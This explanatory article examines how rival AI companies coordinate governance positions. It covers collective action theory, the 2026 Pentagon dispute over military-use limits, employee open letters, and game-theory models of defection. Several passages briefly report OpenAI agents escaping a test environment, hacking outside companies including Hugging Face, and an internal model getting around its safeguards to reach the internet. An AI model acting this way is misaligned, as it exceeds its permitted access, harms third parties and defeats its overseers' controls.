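# Coordinating AI governance positions across organisations: from informal coalitions to standing bodies

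## What coordination between AI organisations is, and when it counts as institutional

Coordination between AI organisations happens when companies that compete to build AI, or the people who work for them, agree on a common rule about the technology and act on it together. Such a rule, called a governance position, states how companies may build or use AI, or who should oversee them. Examples include a refusal to supply AI for mass surveillance and a demand that outsiders test each new model before its release. The parties are mostly frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general models at a given time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

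These rivals and their employees repeatedly took joint positions in 2026, mostly through letters, essays and public pledges. People or companies that act together this way without a charter, staff, budget or agreed procedures form an informal coalition, which can come together or fall apart within a week. A standing body has a charter, staff, a budget and agreed procedures, and continues to exist between crises.

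### Who coordinates, and on what

Employees can coordinate across companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, which slightly blurs the line between staff and company, but an executive's signature on a personal statement does not commit the firm.

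Companies can also sign agreements as companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Sometimes an outside organisation drafts the text, as the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, did with the ten Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that had agreed to the principles by early December.

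The subjects fall roughly into four groups:

- Uses that companies refuse. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reported, that nobody would use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then said it shared these red lines, meaning uses that a company says it will refuse whatever a customer offers.
- Tests before release. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in which independent outsiders test frontier models before the public gets them, a break with what The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* calls the industry's old habit of self-reporting.
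- Incident reports, in which a company tells others what went wrong with its systems.
- The pace of development itself.

Some breaches are easier to see than others. Release dates are public, so if the tests are public too, anyone can notice that a model came out before its tests were finished. It is harder to see a forbidden use, which may be part of a classified contract, or a company training a model faster than it promised, which happens on its own machines.

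Some cooperation between rival AI companies needs no special effort because each firm protects its own product by taking part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information to catch Chinese competitors who extract results from their models. Coordinating on safety positions is harder because everyone benefits, but only the companies that keep their promises bear the burden.

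### Why a joint position is hard to hold

Suppose three companies all believe that a new model needs three months of testing. If all three wait, their customers get safer products and no company loses business to the others. But each knows that it could win customers and investors by releasing after one month while the others are still testing, and that a rival might do this first. So each has a reason to cut its tests. If all of them do, their market positions stay about the same, but their products are riskier.

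Coordination between AI organisations is a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines this as a situation in which all parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Defecting means breaking the joint position, openly or quietly, to gain an advantage or avoid a burden. Companies outside the agreement can also benefit from it, which gives everyone a further reason to leave the burden to others.

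The argument assumes, as Askell and her co-authors state, that companies gain something by being first. They concede that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Events since then look more like the pessimistic case. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026, explaining that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" with competitors racing ahead. OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, attributes both decisions to competition. This explanation deserves some caution because a company that wants to drop a promise has reason to blame its rivals, but employees of several labs also offer it. The signatories of "Pacing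 the Frontier" wrote that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where two parties each gain by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: the parties trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose little if they cooperate and the others do not, they gain little by cheating, and they all lose a lot if everyone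 cheats.

People can deliberately change several of these conditions. An inspector gives companies grounds for trust, and a fine reduces the gain from cheating. A conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if enough others make and keep it, limits what a company can lose by going first.

### What one person's courage can do

Somebody usually goes first, though, without any such protection. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI threatens humanity. Soon afterwards Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all said that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The resignation gave them an occasion to speak, but the order of events does not prove that it caused their agreement. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July had already shaken Altman. The company's own AI agents had escaped a test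 environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

An executive's refusal can have the same effect. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February to drop its limits on military use, Amodei answered, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported both that answer and OpenAI's declaration of support.

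Such acts work because they create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A hundred engineers may share a worry but keep quiet because each is unsure whether anyone else would support them. When someone makes a real personal sacrifice in public, they all learn at once that the worry is serious, and each knows that the others have learned it too. The next person to sign then takes less risk than the first, because an employer can punish one dissenter more easily than a thousand.

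None of this keeps a position in place a year later. An employee can resign only once, and afterwards has no vote in the company and cannot see what it is doing. The people most willing to leave are probably those who would have objected loudest to the next broken promise. An executive's refusal lasts only while that executive keeps the post and the board tolerates it. Even the same executive may give way. Amodei ran Anthropic both when it had the safety guarantee and when it dropped it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that major companies' commitments consistently seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

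### Four tests of an institution

Whether a joint position has become institutional depends on what happens when a participant wants to withdraw. Four tests help to determine this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates US stockbrokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), passes all four, so it is a useful benchmark.

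**It keeps acting after its founders leave.** The SEC has governed financial markets through industry bodies of this type since 1934, so the arrangement has outlived everyone who set it up. By contrast, the staff revolt that forced Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 won a decision from one company, which could later reverse it. Google did return to military work, and by the summer of 2025 it held one of four Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

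**It obtains information that members would rather not give.** FINRA examines brokers and investigates suspected violations whether or not the brokers want it to. The closest equivalent in AI is Amodei's September 2026 offer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could reveal much more than a published report does. But Anthropic described the step as a unilateral commitment, and it had given up another unilateral commitment earlier that year. The test is whether the evaluators would keep their access when the company had something to hide.

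**It penalises members who defect.** FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it. A bar is a serious threat because no US brokerage firm may trade securities without belonging to FINRA. The White House accord has no equivalent. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment, which deters somewhat but tends to fade.

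**Its money and authority do not depend on one member's goodwill.** FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from fees on more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker can cut off its funding. Its authority comes from an Act of Congress. Thomas estimates that a comparable AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and the largest few would presumably provide most of the funding. If one of them threatened to leave, the director would have to consider whether the body could still pay its staff before opening an investigation.

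These tests measure a body's durability and power, but not its judgement. FINRA passes them, yet for years it failed to detect the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose firm was one of the thousands it oversaw.

### Coalitions, forums, standard-setters and regulators

People use the names of these bodies loosely, and companies have an interest in using the grander ones.

A coalition is a group that takes a shared position but cannot itself enforce it. A forum is a permanent place where rivals meet and exchange information, but it has no power over them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded one such forum, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It has no legal authority, membership is voluntary, and no government agency supervises it.

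A standard-setter writes specifications or procedures that others may adopt. Brookings notes that electrical codes and the basic protocols of the internet were developed this way. AI companies are now developing common rules for connecting models to outside tools in the same way. A standard has force only when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

A self-regulatory organisation, which the industry runs or pays for, goes further by both writing rules and enforcing them on its members, sometimes under a government agency. It can cover a whole market if a statute backs it, as FINRA does. Without a statute, it sets what *Beyond Training* (2026) calls "a floor that binds only the signatories", and has no power over a company that stays outside or someone who modifies a freely downloadable model at home.

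A public regulator answers to elected officials and takes its powers from legislation, so it can act against firms that never agreed to be regulated. It may also impose harsher measures when the industry's own body fails to act. Few governments have equipped a regulator to oversee frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that Britain lacks, among other things, a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development.

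A single organisation can fit more than one of these categories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported in September 2026 to be planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined. Until the founders define those powers, it is unclear whether the authority will be a standard-setter or a self-regulatory organisation.

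### The case for leaving these decisions to governments or to competition

Many people think no industry body should make such decisions, however well designed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the constitutional version of this argument during the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules, so a company that adds its own policies is taking a power that voters never gave it. He called this "not democratic". Amodei agreed in part, writing that the department and "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he maintained that the technology could not safely be used for two purposes.

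Critics of the Pentagon reach a similar conclusion. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, argue that if the public finds certain military uses of AI unacceptable, it should get laws passed against them rather than expect the Pentagon or a company to protect its interests. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a handful of executives and officials deciding such matters in private, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments decide the pace.

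When one company acts alone, a good reply to the democratic objection is that firms routinely turn down lawful business, and a government that is refused can buy elsewhere. This reply weakens as coordination improves, because the government has no other source if every capable supplier refuses together. The objection therefore applies most strongly to joint refusals of lawful uses, and much less to agreements between companies to test their own products or report their own accidents, which don't take a choice away from an elected government.

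The other camp trusts competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that when AI companies asked for an exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together, the administration responded that the leading companies wanted protection from challengers. Safety rules can also protect the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification scheme requires, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that start-ups would find it much harder to comply.

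Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs would hardly be the main barrier to newcomers. That seems right for a firm training such a model from scratch, but less so for a small firm adapting someone else's model, if the rules apply to it. The "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994 is a warning from finance. Dealers on the Nasdaq market had avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their margins wide, while the industry's own regulator was overseeing them.

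Askell and her co-authors partly answer this worry by arguing that companies can agree not to undercut each other on safety and still compete in research, price and quality, just as car makers compete while all fitting seat belts. This defence doesn't cover an agreement on the pace of development, because such an agreement would restrain research itself.

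## Learning from the 2026 Pentagon dispute

The hardest test of a joint position in 2026 concerned military use. In the last week of February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees and OpenAI's chief executive backed two limits that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. By the end of April, Google and OpenAI had both signed contracts that let the military use their models for any lawful purpose.

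### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic was a trusted military supplier when the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically block a prohibited use.

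In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. From December he exchanged draft wording with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

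Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it. Hegseth also said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. How much pressure this put on Anthropic depended on what its rivals did next.

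Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, but the talks had not ended. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

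### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On the day of Amodei's refusal, employees of Google and OpenAI were already signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" by continuing to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the letter's stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

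The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter described all its signatories as verified current employees, and the organisers presumably verified them. Signatories could keep their names from the public, and about half did.

Press reports give different totals because the list was growing by the hour. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gives an early count. It also mentions a separate letter in which more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives the last count with exact figures for each company, from 28 February.

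| Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| Undated, early | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 | The Decoder |
| 27 February | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |
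| Undated, after the designation | not given | not given | almost 1,000 | TechRadar |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signatories on 28 February made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce and roughly 1% of OpenAI's. Most people at Alphabet do not build AI models, and signatories probably made up a much larger share of those who do. But they were only making a request to management, and signing did not commit them to strike or resign if management refused.

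### OpenAI's separate deal

Altman wrote in a memo to his staff on the evening of 26 February that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* describes the memo, in which he also said that OpenAI would try to reach its own agreement to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI reached one the next day, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

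OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", nearly the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and adds limits that mostly refer to existing law.

OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the contract's weapons clause forbids it only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not gain wider permission by loosening its policy later. That addresses future changes, but the clause still does not require human control where today's rules don't.

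The surveillance clause was weaker at first, prohibiting "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with several existing laws. According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), those laws let agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance that explicitly covers purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The amended text still prohibits only intentional surveillance, so the protection it offers depends on who decides what was intended.

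OpenAI's best argument is that it has some chance of noticing if the military breaches their contract, and could then end it. OpenAI runs its models in its own cloud setup, keeps control of the safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic had a stricter rule but no way of knowing whether the military was following it. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon elsewhere. Outsiders cannot assess the whole arrangement because OpenAI published only parts of the contract.

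OpenAI also presented the deal as an attempt to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Whatever OpenAI intended, the Pentagon gained a replacement supplier on the same day it expelled Anthropic.

In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies". Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman eventually apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

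### Google's looser terms

Google took two more months to reach a deal. In February, after an internal ethics review, it had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, but this became public only on 28 April. On 27 April, more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified military work because Google could not monitor what happened on classified networks. The next day, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* relayed a report that the company had agreed to terms allowing "any lawful government purpose", and Google then confirmed a deal.

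Under Google's contract, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate" human oversight and control. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes this wording as advisory and notes that "appropriate" is undefined. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. That is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company keeps control of its filters.

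| | What the February letter asked companies to refuse | OpenAI's contract, as amended | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Use for domestic mass surveillance | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Says the AI "should not be used for" it without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing without human oversight | Prohibits independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | Says the AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate oversight |
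| Safety filters | No specific demand | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Google publicly defended its Pentagon deal by pointing to the other companies involved. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google's statement that it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies supporting national security. By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and only Anthropic still refused.

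Employees also had less power than in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed the petition against Project Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the new deal because management had never clearly announced it. Another DeepMind scientist, Alex Turner, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this".

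### The Pentagon's case, and the courts' answers

Pentagon officials told Axios in February that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or swiftly deploy autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company deciding what the military may do within the law. Michael argued that such decisions belong to elected government. Officials also worried that a commander cannot rely on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation.

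They offered two examples. In the first, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, states the principle more simply in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military should not have to accept a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

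Much of this is reasonable. Neither Anthropic nor the courts denied that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also label a supplier a security threat for refusing its terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage the American AI industry and discourage experts from debating the technology's risks.

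The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise. She cited the employees' brief, which by then had 38 names on it, as evidence that the measures would discourage others from speaking. The government had not contested that point, so the brief probably reinforced the ruling more than it changed it.

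By contrast, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law in this case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whether or not they mean harm. The majority reasoned that Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude through training, and the military will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

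The two courts also disagreed about what the Pentagon had punished. Judge Lin thought it was Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. majority thought it was the company's refusal of a contract term. Both courts treated public advocacy as protected, so a letter or an essay is relatively safe for other companies, but a refusal to sign, which denies the military a product, may not be. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

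Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the exclusion stands until the court acts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

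### Where the coalition broke

In its first two days, the coalition showed hundreds of people that colleagues and competitors shared their view. The leaders of both companies learned this too, which made silence awkward, at least for OpenAI. Altman answered his staff on the evening of 26 February, promised a company-wide meeting and published contract wording two days later. On 2 March the company announced the stronger surveillance clause. Customers were also complaining, so staff pressure was not the only cause, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI explaining a classified contract so quickly without it.

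According to the letter, the Pentagon could divide the companies only while they did not know where the others stood. Altman had told his staff where he stood in a memo by the night of 26 February, but the Pentagon still divided the companies. Agreeing with a rival does not commit a company to turning down a contract that the rival has just lost. Altman never made that commitment, and he said in the same memo that he wanted a deal.

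From 24 to 27 February the coalition needed a negotiator for all the companies but had none. The signatories could not bind their employers and the organisers were outsiders, so the Pentagon talked to each company separately. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same agreement. OpenAI did ask for equal terms for all the companies, but it asked as part of its own deal, when it was already giving up its main leverage. A joint negotiator could have combined Anthropic's prohibitions with OpenAI's technical checks in a single offer. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides' wording was not too far apart to reconcile, though Hegseth was so opposed to any supplier veto that a joint offer might also have failed.

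There was also no shared text. Everyone used the phrases "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons", but nobody had agreed what they covered, so OpenAI could sign a contract for all lawful purposes and say that it had kept its red lines. Google's spokesperson could say that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight. A usable text would have settled whether purchased data counts as surveillance, whether the limits go further than current law, who controls the filters and whether a member may accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Employees could then have compared OpenAI's contract with it on 28 February, rather than watching two chief executives argue about who was lying.

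Finally, the companies had not agreed on a penalty for making a separate deal. OpenAI suffered a boycott, a resignation and an embarrassing apology, but it kept the contract. Google then accepted weaker terms and attracted less criticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the lack of scrutiny "disappointing". Refusing was far more expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full restrictions stood. By the time the government narrowed the restrictions in court, every other supplier had seen what a refusal might cost. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* lists the government's concession that military contractors could still use Claude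 for other work.

An agreement between OpenAI and Google would still have left out xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms before most of the letter's signatories signed. A joint refusal by the two companies could still have worked in February. Axios reported that xAI's model, Grok, was not a full substitute for Claude, so the Pentagon would have had no obvious replacement. By May the Pentagon had several suppliers, and a refusal by any one of them would have mattered much less.

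## Working out which members will hold and which will defect

OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon one day after its chief executive told staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. Organisers of the next joint position would like to know in advance which members will do the same. Game theory narrows the question to a few quantities that outsiders can estimate, mainly what a member gains by yielding while the others hold, and what it loses if it holds and they yield. It cannot predict what a particular executive will decide.

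### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two AI companies have refused to sell a model for some purpose, and a large customer is pressing them to yield. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 3. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, it wins the whole contract and gets 8, while the company that held loses business and gets −2. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

| One company's payoff | The other holds | The other yields |
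|---|---|---|
| It holds | 3 | −2 |
| It yields | 8 | 0 |

Each company does better by yielding, whatever the other does. It gets 8 rather than 3 if the other holds, and 0 rather than −2 if the other yields. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both yield and get 0, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held.

The game changes if yielding alone is worth only 2, perhaps because engineers would resign or because the company itself thinks the use is dangerous. Each company now prefers to hold if the other holds (3 against 2) and to yield if the other yields (0 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. If p is the chance that the other will hold, holding is at least as good as yielding when 3p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 2p, or when p is at least two-thirds. Credible information that the other company is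 likely to hold can therefore keep the coalition together. It can't in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company does better by yielding even when it is certain the other will hold.

A coalition faces a prisoner's dilemma if a member would still yield when sure that all the others would hold, and an assurance game if it would not. Complaints about the danger of going first fit either game, because the −2 appears in both. The fear behind the prisoner's dilemma comparison in Axios, that a lab which slows down alone will be beaten, fits an assurance game equally well. So does the response to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, which asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident the others would follow.

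Behaviour is better evidence than complaints, and in 2026 it was mixed. OpenAI knew that Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms and pursued a contract anyway, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would. But companies sometimes slowed development unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies acknowledged that delay puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

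These delays were short, and OpenAI had a security problem to fix anyway, so they are weak evidence about an open-ended slowdown. But they suggest that the game varies with the subject. A contract that one rival can win outright looks like a prisoner's dilemma, while a few months' delay for safety work may be closer to an assurance game.

People can also change the payoffs deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff raises the reward for holding, though his company has an interest in making this claim. Safeguards that use a lot of computing power raise the reward for defecting. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after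 the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face has a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

### How large a penalty, and how long a future

A penalty can remove the temptation in the first table. If a company that yields loses F, yielding alone brings 8 − F, which is no better than 3 once F is at least 5. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or any other loss the company cares about. It has to be larger if the company might escape it. If the others catch only half the violations, F must be at least 10.

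Members may still need to trust each other even with a penalty of this size. Suppose F is 6, but a company that holds alone loses 10 instead of 2. It will now hold if the others hold (3 against 2), but yield if they yield (−6 against −10). The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each member needs reasons to expect the others to hold.

Companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly may hold even without a formal penalty. Suppose a company that yields alone gets a payoff of 8 (T, for temptation), while each company gets 3 if all hold (R, for reward) and 0 if all yield (P, for punishment). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Suppose also that each company holds until somebody yields, and that everyone yields for good after that.

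- A company that always holds gets R in every round, worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).
- A company that yields now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (8 − 3)/(8 − 0) = 0.625

δ combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. A company that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, but sees only a 60% chance that the competition will still be open by then, has a δ of 0.54 and will yield. This is a serious problem in AI, where some executives and researchers think that the first company to build a system that improves itself could gain a permanent lead. Such a belief lowers δ and raises T at the same time. If T were 30, the condition would be δ ≥ 0.9.

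The result also assumes that the others see a defection before the next round. If they take k rounds to notice, the defector collects T in each of them and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.625. With a delay of two rounds δ must be at least 0.79, and with four rounds 0.89. A coalition can therefore tolerate less patient members on release dates, which everyone can see, than on classified contracts. The result also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If members knew, they would all yield in that round because there would be no future cooperation to protect. That would remove the reason to hold in the round before, and so on back to the start.

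### Why unanimity is fragile

If each company holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, five companies all hold with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If a coalition of five needs only four members to hold, its chance of success rises to 0.92, because the probability that exactly one defects is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.33, which is added to the 0.59.

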